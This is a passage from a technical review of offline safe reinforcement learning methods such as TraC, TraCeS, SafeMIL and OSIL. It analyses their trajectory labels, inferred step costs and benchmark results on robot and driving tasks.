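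$$\sigma(\psi) = \frac{0.925\,\lambda_d}{0.925\,\lambda_d + \lambda_u}.$$

This is 0.13 with the printed equation, so the policy moves away from both trajectories and keeps something like a safety margin below the limit. The inverted ratio gives 0.71, and the policy imitates both trajectories. Anyone reimplementing TraC would do well to try both versions and compare the results with the published ones.

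### What the derivation does not establish

The score is derived from the optimal advantage for reward, but the labels depend on both reward and safety. In the example, the trajectory with a return of 900 is the best by reward but is labeled undesirable, so a policy that learns from this label isn't estimating the reward advantage. The formula still applies formally, because Hejna and colleagues prove that any policy is optimal for some reward function in their framework. For TraC, that reward function could be $\alpha\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ itself. Since this holds for a reckless policy as well as a careful one, it isn't evidence that the learned policy balances reward and cost well.

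In some cases no fixed trade-off between return and cost can reproduce the labels. With $y = 0$, subtracting any penalty above about 14.3 per unit of cost from the return ranks the three desirable trajectories above the two undesirable ones. With $y = 50$, as in the SafetyGymnasium experiments, no penalty does this, because the return and cost of the desirable trajectory (700, 38) are a weighted average of those of two undesirable ones, 80 percent (800, 45) and 20 percent (300, 10). Its penalized return is therefore the same weighted average of theirs and can't exceed both. The network can still separate the trajectories by their individual states and actions, but then it's learning to recognize particular trajectories rather than a consistent balance of reward against safety.

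The regret model also measures the quality of decisions, whereas TraC labels trajectories by their outcomes. Knox and colleagues show that ranking by regret is equivalent to ranking by return if two segments start in the same state, run until the episode ends and involve no randomness. Many DSRL episodes start in different layouts, which breaks the first condition. Suppose a perfect driver would earn 900 on a clear course and 620 on a crowded one. A return of 700 on the clear course has a regret of 200, while 600 on the crowded course has a regret of only 20. TraC still gives the first trajectory the higher weight, and a lower $x$ would remove the second from the desirable group.

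The most serious gap is that the cost limit affects the loss only through the labels, which record whether a trajectory exceeded the limit but not by how much. If the trajectory (800, 45) had a cost of 450 instead, its label and every weight in the example would be unchanged. A policy that has a cost of 30 in nine episodes out of ten and reproduces this trajectory in the tenth would have a safe average cost of 31.5 with the original trajectory, but an average of 72, nearly twice the limit, if the trajectory's cost were 450. TraC would train the same policy in both cases because the recorded states, actions and labels are the same.

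A policy whose episodes followed the same distribution as the desirable group would satisfy the limit, since every trajectory in that group does. But the loss measures only how likely the policy is to take recorded actions in recorded states. Small steering errors can take a car to positions that neither group contains, where the loss has no effect on what the policy does. The reference policy doesn't prevent this, because its output in those positions never enters the loss. Only experiments can therefore show whether TraC's policies stay under the limit.

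## What TraC's experiments show and where it fails

TraC's average cost stays within the limit on 34 of the 38 DSRL tasks. Gong and colleagues followed the benchmark's standard evaluation, so each task's average covers nine policies (three cost limits with three random seeds each), each run for 20 episodes. The table gives the averages for each suite, normalized reward followed by normalized cost. BC-Safe clones the safe trajectories, and CDT is the constrained decision transformer.

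| Method | SafetyGymnasium | BulletSafetyGym | MetaDrive | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TraC | 0.40 / 0.92 | 0.61 / 0.52 | 0.53 / 0.55 | 34 |
| BC-Safe | 0.34 / 0.75 | 0.52 / 0.82 | 0.18 / 0.58 | 31 |
| CDT | 0.54 / 1.06 | 0.68 / 1.04 | 0.42 / 0.80 | 21 |

The baseline figures match those that Liu and colleagues published with the benchmark, so Gong and colleagues apparently did not retune these methods. TraC's figures vary slightly between tables, so differences of a few hundredths mean little. Its average cost on BulletSafetyGym is 0.55 in the full results instead of 0.52, and its cost on the AntCircle task is 0.91 in one place and 0.98 in another.

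TraC improves on BC-Safe most clearly on MetaDrive, where it gets a higher reward on all nine driving tasks. BC-Safe's average cost there is misleading because most of it comes from one task with a cost of 3.25. Its average on the other eight is 0.24, so BC-Safe usually drives far more cautiously than the limit requires. TraC incurs about half the allowed cost and gets nearly three times BC-Safe's reward.

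On SafetyGymnasium, TraC improves only slightly on BC-Safe. Each meets the limit on 17 of the 21 tasks, and on the 16 where both meet it, the average reward is 0.33 for TraC and 0.29 for BC-Safe. On two tasks in which a car must press buttons, TraC's policies count as safe, but their normalized rewards are −0.03 and −0.08, which means they earn less on average than the worst recorded trajectory.

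CDT earns more reward than TraC in two suites, but it exceeds the safety limit on 17 tasks. On MetaDrive, two tasks where CDT exceeds the limit raise its average reward. On the seven MetaDrive tasks where CDT stays within the limit, its reward averages 0.29 and TraC's averages 0.46.

### Tasks over the limit and just under it

TraC fails on four tasks, all from SafetyGymnasium. In two, a car drives in circles, and in the other two, a simulated animal runs or swims under a speed limit. The table gives normalized costs and adds BC-All, which imitates the entire dataset, including the unsafe trajectories.

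| Task | TraC | BC-Safe | CDT | BC-All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarCircle1 | 1.85 | 1.38 | 1.73 | 4.39 |
| CarCircle2 | 2.33 | 3.38 | 2.53 | 6.44 |
| SwimmerVelocity | 3.21 | 1.07 | 0.96 | 4.72 |
| HalfCheetahVelocity | 2.50 | 0.54 | 0.01 | 13.10 |

These four tasks account for more than half of the suite's total cost. The other 17 average about 0.53, so the suite's average of 0.92 describes neither group well.

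None of the eight methods compared meets the cost limit on either circle task, and TraC has the lowest cost on CarCircle2, so these two failures are little evidence of a weakness specific to TraC. Its results on the speed-limited tasks are stronger evidence, because simpler methods do much better on them.

On SwimmerVelocity, cloning itself causes part of the problem. Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, repeated the BC-Safe experiment with a cost limit of 20 and five seeds. Although every training trajectory was safe, the cloned swimmer's average cost was 37. Their own method scores trajectories with a learned measure of safety and clones the best ones. On this task, only 14.5 percent of the trajectories it selected were unsafe, but the resulting policy still had a cost of 59. Small imitation errors evidently raise the swimmer's cost a great deal, and better labels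 alone would not remove those errors.

HalfCheetahVelocity is different because cloning the safe trajectories works there. Haroon and Fleming measured a cost of 3 against the limit of 20. Something that TraC does and BC-Safe doesn't must therefore make the policy less safe. One candidate is the setting $y = 50$, which TraC uses only on SafetyGymnasium and which labels the lower-return half of the safe trajectories undesirable. In a running task, these are mostly the slow ones, so the labels push the policy toward higher speeds. TraC's reward on the task is 0.96, almost the same as BC-All's 0.97. But the same settings gave a reward of 0.97 and a cost of only 0.15 on AntVelocity, so this can't be the whole explanation.

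Several successes are narrow. Two tasks in which a point robot presses buttons have costs of 0.91 each, AntCircle has 0.91 or 0.98 depending on the table, and HopperVelocity has 0.98, listed as 0.98 ± 0.37 in the full results. If 0.37 is the standard deviation across the nine policies, at least one of them exceeded its own limit.

TraC can be expected to produce costs close to the limit because its labels treat a trajectory one unit below the limit as fully safe. When riskier behaviour brings higher returns, the safe trajectories with the highest returns tend to have costs near the limit, and TraC puts these in the desirable group. Haroon and Fleming found a related effect in cloning, using a filter that ranks trajectories by how safe they are instead of accepting everything below the limit. On the 11 tasks where their filter and BC-Safe both met the limit, the filter's normalized cost averaged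 0.46, compared with 0.53 for BC-Safe.

### Which parts of the method matter

Gong and colleagues varied TraC's settings one at a time on a few tasks. In AntCircle, a four-legged robot runs in a circle; in CarPush1, a car pushes an object; and in mediummean, a car drives on moderately difficult roads in moderate traffic.

Increasing $x$, the share of safe trajectories labelled desirable, lowered the cost on AntCircle without changing the reward, and lowered both on mediummean. This fits the explanation above, since a larger $x$ adds trajectories with lower returns, whose costs are usually further below the limit. Changing $y$, the share of safe trajectories labelled undesirable, had less consistent effects. The cost on AntCircle was lowest at $y = 0$, whereas a higher $y$ reduced both cost and reward on mediummean. Neither task belongs to SafetyGymnasium, so we can't tell from these tests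 whether $y = 50$ caused the failure on HalfCheetahVelocity.

The minimum weight $\delta$ has little effect. On mediummean, reward was 0.74 at the standard $\delta = 0.7$ and 0.65 at $\delta = 1$, where all desirable trajectories count equally. It was 0.68 at $\delta = 0$, which favours high returns most strongly. On AntCircle, reward hardly changed.

Raising the group balance $\eta$ reduced reward on two of the three tasks. Gong and colleagues call the cost stable, but on AntCircle it was 0.98, 0.98, 1.18 and 0.92 as $\eta$ rose from 0.25 to 2. The values show no trend, so the 1.18 is probably noise. Noise of that size could push the cost over the limit on any task where TraC only narrowly met it.

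A lower temperature $\alpha$ was associated with lower cost on all three tasks. The temperature multiplies the trajectory score, so at a lower temperature the policy has to move further from the reference to reach the same score, and the loss takes longer to level off. Since the reference imitates both safe and unsafe trajectories, moving further from it plausibly makes the policy safer.

Gong and colleagues also trained on only one of the two groups, again on three tasks. With undesirable trajectories alone, the policy generally got very little reward, and on AntCircle its cost was very high. It had learned which recorded actions to avoid but not what to do instead. With desirable trajectories alone, reward was high and cost fairly low. Using both groups gave the best results.

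Unlike BC-Safe, TraC prefers safe trajectories with high returns and also learns from undesirable trajectories. A much simpler method could copy the preference for high returns by cloning only the top half of the safe trajectories, ranked by return. The comparison on 38 tasks doesn't include that control, so it can't show how much of TraC's advantage comes from classification.

Haroon and Fleming tried something similar. When a statistical check certified that a selection contained few unsafe trajectories, they kept only the half with the higher returns and cloned it. On the four tasks where this applied, cost stayed within the limit, and reward changed by no more than the measurement uncertainty. When they skipped the check on HopperVelocity, where the selection contained many unsafe trajectories, the same step raised the cost to 82, above the limit of 20. Filtering by return therefore did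 not measurably improve reward on the four certified tasks, and it was dangerous when the safety labels were unreliable. They did not test the driving tasks, where TraC's gain is largest.

### The cloned policy as starting point and as reference

TraC starts training from the cloned policy and also uses it as the reference in the trajectory score. Two ablations by Gong and colleagues on the eight BulletSafetyGym tasks help separate these roles. One omitted the cloning stage, and the other replaced the reference with a uniform distribution, which gives every action in every state the same probability.

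| Version | Average reward | Average cost | Cost on AntCircle | Average cost on the other seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TraC | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.45 |
| Uniform reference | 0.61 | 0.99 | 4.73 | 0.45 |
| No cloning stage | 0.12 | 2.71 | 0.00 | 3.10 |

AntCircle alone produces the higher average cost with a uniform reference. On the other seven tasks, the two versions have practically the same cost and nearly identical rewards. Gong and colleagues conclude from the average that a uniform reference lets the policy drift away from the data. But the similar results on those seven tasks suggest that the uniform-reference runs still started from the cloned policy, and that most of the benefit of cloning comes from that starting point. Comparing the policy with the clone during training seems to matter much less.

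The trajectory score helps to explain why omitting the cloning stage is so harmful. An untrained network is a very poor reference, so a policy can easily outperform it. Suppose the network's squared error is 0.5 at every step of a 500-step episode, with $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\gamma = 0.99$. A policy that only halves this error on a desirable trajectory has a score of about 5, and the classifier gives that trajectory a probability of 0.99. The loss on the trajectory is then close to zero, although the policy still imitates it badly.

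A uniform reference doesn't create this problem, because it adds the same constant to the score of every trajectory of equal length. If that constant is zero, the score of a desirable trajectory is $-\alpha$ times the policy's own discounted squared error. This score can't rise above zero, so the pull toward desirable trajectories never falls below half its full strength. For these trajectories the loss works much like ordinary cloning, which is a reasonable way to train a policy that already starts close to the data.

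The failure on AntCircle remains unexplained. With a uniform reference, the policy had a reward of 0.55 and a cost of 4.73, close to the 0.58 and 4.9 from cloning the entire dataset. One would expect such figures if the policy had stayed near its starting point, so they don't support the idea that it drifted away from the data. Gong and colleagues do not report a run with random initial weights and the cloned reference, which would more cleanly separate the cloned policy's role as a starting point from its role as a reference.

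### A new policy for every limit

Because the labels depend on the cost limit, a TraC policy works for only one limit. An operator who wants a stricter limit can reuse the cloned reference policy but has to relabel the data and repeat the classification stage. The DSRL evaluation required 342 runs of that stage (38 tasks, three limits and three seeds).

Liu and colleagues listed this lack of flexibility as an open problem in 2023. At the time, only methods that treat control as sequence prediction, such as CDT, could handle a new limit without substantial retraining. *Constraint-Conditioned Actor-Critic for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* takes another approach, making the limit an input to the policy and its critic.

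A policy that takes a cost limit as input can still exceed it. Haroon and Fleming gave CDT a range of cost targets on eight tasks in which a robot must reach goals or press buttons. Its actual cost barely changed with the target, and it exceeded the limit even when the target was one fifth of the limit. Retraining TraC when the limit changes is slower, but it lets TraC learn from different labels.

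Small changes to the cost limit may not require new labels. *DexDICE* (2026) describes an imitation method that learns from one set of safe trajectories and one set of high-return trajectories. In one test, the cost threshold for the safe set ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 times the benchmark's limit, and the policies met the original limit at every setting. Nobody appears to have run the same test on TraC, which also uses the threshold to decide what the policy should avoid.

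Choosing the other settings is a more serious obstacle to using TraC outside a benchmark. Gong and colleagues use different values of $x$, $y$, the temperature, the discount, the group balance and the segment length in each suite. They say they set $x$ and $y$ empirically, and suggest that further tuning for individual tasks may improve the results. In a simulator, a researcher can compare values by running the trained policies and counting their violations. To do the same, a factory with only recorded data would have to run possibly unsafe policies on its machines, which offline learning is meant to avoid.

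Trajectories held back from training are a poor test of safety. They can show how well the policy separates desirable recordings from undesirable ones, but a policy that does this well can still exceed the cost limit when it reaches unfamiliar states. The choice of return threshold can also determine whether a policy is safe. In *DexDICE*, three settings of the threshold, none of them the default, produced costs above the limit.

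Haroon and Fleming show one way to reduce this dependence on the simulator. They set their selection threshold using 200 recorded trajectories, each labelled only by whether it exceeded the limit. The procedure has at most a 10 percent chance of certifying a selection that is more than 25 percent unsafe. If no threshold passes, it uses a cautious selection without a certificate. They then applied the method, with every setting frozen, to five BulletSafetyGym tasks and met the limit on all five. However, the guarantee covers only the training data and does not bound the cost of the policy cloned from them.

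### Labels on segments

On SafetyGymnasium and MetaDrive, TraC trains on segments three quarters and one quarter of a trajectory long. Each segment gets the label of the whole trajectory, regardless of what happened during the segment.

For example, a trajectory of 1,000 steps with a cost of 1 in every step from 450 to 550 and no other cost is undesirable at a limit of 40. A random segment of 250 steps can start anywhere from step 0 to step 750. It misses the costly stretch if it starts before step 200 or after step 550, which is 400 of the 750 possible starting points. About 53 percent of the segments labelled undesirable therefore contain no cost. At the length used on SafetyGymnasium, 750 steps, every segment of this trajectory would include the whole costly stretch.

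Some of the cost-free segments may still be labeled correctly, because a segment that ends at step 450 can contain the mistake that led to the violations. But the segments that start after step 550, which make up 27 percent of the total, can't have contributed to the violations. TraC still trains the policy to avoid the actions in these segments.

Desirable labels can be wrong too. Suppose a trajectory has a total cost of 38, all of it within 250 steps. A segment covering those steps is labelled desirable, although a policy that behaved this way for all 1,000 steps would have a cost of 152.

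One remedy is to judge each segment by its own cost. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2025) does this in PreSa, a successor to TraC that learns from comparisons between segments and from a safety label on each one. PreSa scales the cost limit to the length of the segment, so a limit of 40 over 1,000 steps becomes 10 over 250. In the example above, a segment that ends at step 450 would count as safe even if it contains the mistake.

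Labels of this kind work badly for cloning. In the PreSa experiments, Gong and colleagues compared BC-Safe, which clones whole trajectories, with a version that clones all segments within the scaled limit. Average cost rose from 0.63 with whole trajectories to 1.20 with segments on ten SafetyGymnasium tasks, and from 0.86 to 2.42 on four BulletSafetyGym tasks. Haroon and Fleming found that cloning safe trajectories met the limit on 12 of 15 tasks, while cloning safe segments met it on only two. They argue that avoiding a hazard takes many coordinated steps, and that selecting anything shorter than a whole trajectory breaks up those steps. Selecting by segment also includes low-cost stretches of unsafe trajectories, such as fast approaches to obstacles that the robot hits later.

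Inherited labels may therefore be the less harmful option. PreSa learns from unsafe segments as well as safe ones and does better than segment cloning. It meets the cost limit on 14 of the 17 tasks in its main results. TraC meets it on 16 of the same 17, but it has access to the true rewards and costs, and PreSa doesn't. On one drone task, Gong and colleagues found that PreSa's cost fell as segments became longer. TraC's published ablations don't vary segment length.

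TraC meets the cost limit on all nine MetaDrive tasks despite its short segments, probably because of how Liu and colleagues collected the data. They recorded policies with different tolerances for cost, so a reckless drive probably comes from a policy that is reckless throughout. A segment covering a quarter of that drive then shows behaviour that TraC's policy should avoid, even if the segment contains no collision. If the data came from a careful driver who had one accident, most segments of the bad drive would look just like segments of the good ones, and TraC's policy would learn almost nothing about the accident from their labels.

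## Finding the unsafe steps when only whole trajectories are labelled

The DSRL datasets record a cost for every step, and TraC uses these costs only to sort the trajectories. Real recordings often lack per-step costs. A reviewer may have marked a drive as unacceptable without noting when it went wrong, and it can be hard to write a cost function that agrees with such judgements. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) gives the example of a car leaving its lane, which is reasonable at low speed to avoid a pothole but not at high speed on a clear road.

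Working out which steps made a trajectory unsafe is a credit-assignment problem, and one label is not enough to solve it. Suppose a car cruises, closes in on the vehicle ahead, changes lanes, brakes hard and cruises again, and a reviewer labels the drive unsafe. With a cost limit of 2, all three sets of step costs in the table are consistent with that label.

| Costs | Cruise | Close up | Change lane | Brake | Cruise | Total |
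|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3 |

A policy trained on A would avoid lane changes, while one trained on C would treat every action as equally dangerous. If the limit is also unknown, even more cost assignments fit the labels. For example, the labels stay the same if we multiply the costs and the limit by ten, or if we add 0.2 to the cost of every step and 1 to the limit, as long as all trajectories have five steps.

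More labels can narrow the choice. If the reviewer accepts a second drive with the same steps except for the lane change, that rules out C, because its total for that drive is 2.4, which exceeds the limit. If the reviewer also reports that the first drive was already unsafe by the end of the lane change, only A remains, because B's total is 2 at that point and doesn't exceed the limit.

### Multiplying step credits in TraCeS

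TraCeS uses a recurrent network, which reads a trajectory one step at a time and keeps a running summary of it. The network estimates the probability $p_t$ that the trajectory has not violated the constraint by step $t$. Low and colleagues assume that later actions can't undo a violation, so this probability can only stay the same or fall. Starting from $p_0 = 1$, it factorizes as

$$p_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} k_t, \qquad k_t = \frac{p_t}{p_{t-1}}, \qquad 0 < k_t \le 1 .$$

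The factor $k_t$ is the credit of step $t$. A credit near 1 means that the step adds little evidence of a violation, and a low credit marks a sharp drop in the probability. The negative logarithm of the credit then serves as the cost of the step. For the five-step drive, the network might produce these values:

| Step | Credit $k_t$ | Probability of no violation so far | Cost $-\log k_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
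| Cruise | 0.98 | 0.980 | 0.020 |
| Close up | 0.95 | 0.931 | 0.051 |
| Change lane | 0.20 | 0.186 | 1.609 |
| Brake | 0.90 | 0.168 | 0.105 |
| Cruise | 0.99 | 0.166 | 0.010 |

The whole drive has a 17 percent probability of being acceptable and a total cost of 1.80, of which the lane change contributes 90 percent.

Training adjusts the network until these products match the labels. The factorization alone doesn't identify the unsafe step, since five credits of 0.70 would also give about 17 percent. But the same network must also fit the safe trajectories, so steps common in safe driving must have credits near 1. Low and colleagues describe the resulting costs as a substitute that is useful for control, and do not claim to recover the true ones.

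In their tests, each step had a true cost of 0 or 1, and the limit on the total was 25. The learned cost tended to peak near the step at which the total crossed the limit, even though each earlier violation had added just as much to the total. The peak therefore shows when the trajectory became unacceptable, but not every step that contributed.

When training a policy, Low and colleagues require at least 90 percent of its trajectories to be acceptable. They replace this requirement with a limit of $-\log 0.9 \approx 0.105$ on the expected total of the learned costs, which is easier to enforce but stricter. If a policy's trajectories are all either certainly safe or like the one in the table, the original requirement allows one in nine to be like the table's, while the replacement allows only one in 18.

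Low and colleagues train the policy online, using a Lagrangian method that runs it in a simulator for up to 10 million steps. They regularly label the new trajectories on which the network is least certain and retrain the network. Only the network's initial training uses recorded data, from DSRL. After this stage, the network classified 89 to 97 percent of held-out trajectories correctly. Its costs might therefore be useful to an offline method, but they did not test this.

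TraCeS kept the average cost below the limit of 25 on all 12 simulated robot tasks, using about 2,600 to 8,800 labelled trajectories per task. A simpler network, which learned a cost for each step together with an unknown limit, exceeded 25 on seven tasks. When both had only 1,000 labelled trajectories, TraCeS still kept the cost within 25 on all 12 tasks, while the simpler network did so on two. Using fewer labelled trajectories reduced the reward on some tasks, by a quarter for a two-legged walker.

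However, each of these trajectories has many labels. Every 20 steps, or every five on the shorter tasks, Low and colleagues label the trajectory up to that point. An episode of 1,000 steps therefore has 50 labels, which together narrow the violation down to a 20-step window. With 5,000 trajectories, each labelled only once at the end, TraCeS met the limit on only two of four tasks. Its average cost on one of the others, a running task called HalfCheetah, was 50.8.

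Low and colleagues also tested the method with wrong labels by randomly flipping some of the labels on four tasks, again with 1,000 trajectories. The cost stayed within the limit on three tasks when 10 percent of the labels were wrong, and on only one when 20 percent were wrong. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the cost rose from 18.0 to 33.9 with just 5 percent of the labels wrong, although they call the method robust to moderate noise.

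In a small test with human labels, a reviewer marked whether the simulated cheetah fell within 150 steps, for 100 trajectories in each of three runs. The trained policies stayed upright in 67 percent of their evaluation trajectories, against 50 percent for the better of two other methods. The results varied so much between runs that this difference is only weak evidence that the method is better.

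*Beyond Task Completion* (Kang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar product to label the trajectories of computer-use agents, which operate a desktop with mouse and keyboard. It places hazards such as phishing pages in ordinary tasks and gives each step a factor of 0 if the step triggers a hazard and 1 otherwise. The factors are multiplied, so one triggered hazard makes the whole trajectory unsafe even if the agent later repairs the damage. A detector checks every step, so the time of the violation is known. The agent learns safe behaviour by imitating example trajectories, before a final stage of online reinforcement learning that rewards only task completion.

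### Bags of trajectories in SafeMIL

In *SafeMIL*, Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2025) train entirely offline and use labels only for unsafe behaviour. For each task they take 50 "non-preferred" trajectories from DSRL, which have high returns and high costs. They add 200 unlabelled trajectories, some of the same kind and some with high returns and low costs. They remove all rewards and step costs from both sets.

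The method uses multiple-instance learning, in which each label applies to a group of examples, called a bag. In the standard version, a bag is positive if it contains at least one positive example. For instance, a pathologist might label a slide as containing cancer without marking which patches of tissue are cancerous.

In SafeMIL, the examples in a bag are trajectories, and a positive example is a safe one. Drawing $K$ trajectories from the non-preferred set always gives a negative bag. A bag of $K$ unlabelled trajectories contains at least one safe trajectory with probability

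$$1-(1-\alpha)^K,$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of safe trajectories in the unlabelled set. If one in ten is safe, this probability is 10 percent for a bag of one, 57 percent for a bag of eight and practically 100 percent for a bag of 128, the size that Burnwal and colleagues use.

A network $\hat c(s,a)$ gives every step a cost between 0 and 1. The score $S$ of a bag is the average discounted cost of its trajectories, and training minimizes

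$$-\log \sigma\big(S(B_{\text{non-preferred}}) - S(B_{\text{unlabelled}})\big).$$

This loss falls as the non-preferred bag's score rises above the unlabelled bag's. Burnwal and colleagues argue that the scores should have this order whenever the unlabelled bag contains a safe trajectory, but they assume that all non-preferred trajectories have similar costs. One safe trajectory in a bag of 128 lowers the average by less than 1 percent, so modest variation among the other 127 could hide its effect. Large bags probably help more by averaging out this variation than by including a safe trajectory. In the experiments, large bags made the policy safer on a swimming task but had no clear effect on Point-Goal1, a navigation task.

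Because a score is a sum over steps, the network can separate the bags only by how often they contain particular states and actions. If the reckless drivers in a dataset mostly drove at night, the network could learn to treat darkness as unsafe.

In practice, the bags hold short pieces of trajectories, five steps long for tasks with a speed limit and ten for navigation. Many pieces of an unsafe trajectory show safe behaviour, so a negative bag contains mislabelled examples. Burnwal and colleagues argue that the bag's average cost should still be higher if the bag is large enough. They do not test the method with deliberately wrong labels.

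The learned cost enters policy training as a weight on each unlabelled trajectory,

$$w(\tau) = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_t \gamma^t \hat c(s_t,a_t)\Big),$$

and the policy clones all the unlabelled trajectories with these weights. With $\beta = 0.5$, the value in the experiments, a trajectory with a learned cost of 1 counts 55 times as much as one with a learned cost of 3. SafeMIL thus adds its step costs back together before using them, and in effect selects whole trajectories, as Haroon and Fleming do with a fixed threshold. Weighting each step by its own learned cost gave similar results on the two tasks where Burnwal and colleagues tried it. This kind of training needs no critic, but it also gives the user no direct way to set a cost limit.

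The table shows the average cost on six tasks, minus the cost of a COptiDICE policy that had access to the true rewards and costs. The comparison method learns to prefer single unlabelled trajectories to single non-preferred ones, then weights each step when cloning.

| Task | Cloning all unlabelled data | Single-trajectory comparison | SafeMIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d-Velocity | 14.7 | 9.3 | 1.2 |
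| Swimmer-Velocity | 89.8 | 60.4 | 10.2 |
| Ant-Velocity | 38.5 | 25.7 | 0.9 |
| Point-Circle2 | 83.4 | 4.8 | 39.2 |
| Point-Goal1 | 10.3 | 11.0 | 5.6 |
| Point-Button1 | −10.7 | −15.1 | −10.3 |

SafeMIL does much better on the three tasks with a speed limit and much worse on Point-Circle2. A policy with a value near zero may still be unsafe, because COptiDICE itself was far over the cost limit on average in the DSRL comparison. On Point-Button1, even cloning all the data gave a lower cost than COptiDICE. Some episodes are also much worse than the averages suggest. On Swimmer-Velocity, the worst fifth of SafeMIL's episodes had a cost 56 higher than the COptiDICE average.

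The data make the task easier than it would be with real logs, because Burnwal and colleagues use only trajectories from the top and bottom quarters of the cost range. On Walker2d-Velocity, the safe trajectories have an average cost of 12 and the non-preferred ones 325.

### What OSIL changes

The same researchers remove this gap in their next method, *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026), which allows unlabelled trajectories of any cost if their returns are high. It also compares one short piece of a non-preferred trajectory with one short piece of an unlabelled one, instead of using bags. A second loss gives steps from the same piece similar internal representations. Without it, the policies were less safe on every task except Swimmer-Velocity.

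The larger change is in policy training. OSIL trains a critic $Q_{\hat c}$ to predict the future total of the learned cost and then minimizes

$$-\log \pi(a|s) + \alpha\, Q_{\hat c}(s_0,\pi(s_0)).$$

The first term clones the unlabelled data, and the second pushes the policy toward actions with a lower predicted cost. The weight $\alpha$ depends on how the predicted cost of the policy's actions compares with that of the recorded actions. It is 2.7 times its base value when the policy's cost is 1 higher, and 0.37 times when it is 1 lower. Because of the second term, the policy can improve on the recorded actions, which SafeMIL's weighted cloning doesn't attempt. But the critic then has to predict costs for actions that may be missing from the data, and only the cloning term keeps the policy close to the data. Burnwal and colleagues start from a problem with a cost limit, but the limit doesn't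 appear in this loss or in the rule for $\alpha$.

OSIL used 50 non-preferred trajectories for each of the same six tasks. On average, its cost was nearly 2.8 times lower than that of the best baseline, measured relative to a constrained decision transformer with access to the true rewards and costs. SafeMIL was not among the baselines, so this result doesn't show that OSIL is better than SafeMIL. Burnwal and colleagues also ran OSIL with the true step costs in place of the learned ones. This made almost no difference on the tasks with a speed limit but improved the results on Point-Circle2. The reason is unclear, because the learned costs added up to the true trajectory totals on Point-Circle2 but only partly matched them on Swimmer-Velocity. The difference might arise because learned costs can have the right total but be assigned to the wrong steps.

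On Point-Circle2, OSIL's performance declined gradually as the number of non-preferred trajectories fell from 50 to 5, and as the share wrongly included among them rose from 0 to 50 percent. With 20 percent wrongly included, OSIL still did better than every baseline.

When the non-preferred trajectories had low returns as well as high costs, neither OSIL nor any baseline learned a safe policy on the two tasks tested. Burnwal and colleagues explain that a robot can earn a low return in many ways, such as standing still or heading in the wrong direction, and a few examples can't cover them all. This could seriously limit OSIL in practice, because an accident often prevents a machine from completing its task, so the accident reports a company already has may be unsuitable as non-preferred examples.

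### Spreading a stop signal over earlier steps

Sometimes the only safety label is that a monitor stopped the episode. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the monitor acts at the first violation, so the recording ends there. Unlike a reviewer's verdict on a whole drive, this label identifies the step at which the violation occurred, though not the earlier decisions that led to it.

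A simple approach would give the last step of every stopped episode a cost of 1 and all other steps a cost of 0. A critic would then have to learn the danger of earlier steps from these rare final costs. Gelo and colleagues instead train a recurrent network to predict the episode's cost, 1 if the monitor stopped it and 0 otherwise, from the steps so far. If $\hat C_t$ is the prediction after step $t$ and $\hat C_0 = 0$, the cost of the step is the change in the prediction,

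$$\tilde c_t = \hat C_t - \hat C_{t-1}.$$

The last step also receives whatever correction is needed to make the costs add up to the true 0 or 1. For example:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped episode: prediction | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.95 | |
| Stopped episode: step cost | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 1 |
| Safe episode: prediction | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.05 | |
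| Safe episode: step cost | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.25 | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0 |

In the safe episode, the car recovered after a dangerous third step, and the steps that reduced the danger have negative costs. TraCeS can't represent a recovery this way because its probability of no violation never rises.

Since the totals stay the same, Gelo and colleagues prove that the new costs permit the same policies and have the same best policy as the original costs. The proof works for any prediction network, even an untrained one, so it doesn't show that the costs fall on the right steps. It also applies to undiscounted sums. With a discount of 0.99, moving a cost from step 100 to step 50 increases its discounted value by 65 percent, so a discounted critic would solve a slightly different problem.

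The last stage runs BCQ-Lag, the Lagrangian baseline introduced earlier, on the recorded steps and their new costs. Any other offline method that uses step costs could replace it. Unlike TraCeS, this procedure collects no new labels and does not run the policy during training.

Gelo and colleagues tested the method on a highway simulator and on a robot arm that must reach a target without entering a spherical hazard, using 5,000 recorded episodes for each, all labelled by an automatic monitor. They report that violations fell roughly fivefold without a statistically significant loss of return, but a moderate loss could easily go undetected with only a few training runs per method. On the highway, the method also had fewer violations than both BCQ-Lag with the original final-step costs and a classifier trained to recognize dangerous steps.

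For each method, Gelo and colleagues trained policies with several cost limits and reported the one with the fewest violations. The results depend on this choice, which an offline user couldn't make safely. The researchers took the limits from percentiles of the episode costs in the dataset, which is puzzling because those costs can only be 0 or 1.

Two tests on the highway task added labelling errors. One moved the labelled stop by up to 15 steps in either direction, and the other flipped the labels of 20 percent of the episodes. The method's violations increased less than those of the classifier or of BCQ-Lag with final-step costs. Errors in the stop time probably matter less for this method because it already spreads the cost over many steps.

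Gelo and colleagues acknowledge that their network learns which situations tend to come before a violation, not which actions cause it. If drivers in the data usually brake hard just before a collision, hard braking will raise the predicted cost, and the policy may learn to avoid the one action that could have prevented the crash.

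## How LSPC confines a policy to a safe latent region

LSPC limits the actions a policy can produce, whereas TraC and the methods that infer step costs select which recorded behaviour a policy should imitate. LSPC trains a decoder network, mostly on recorded actions with low cost, to turn a state and a list of numbers, called a code, into an action. The policy chooses only the code. If every code it can choose decodes to a safe action, the policy can maximize reward without any further safeguard.

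### Choosing codes instead of actions

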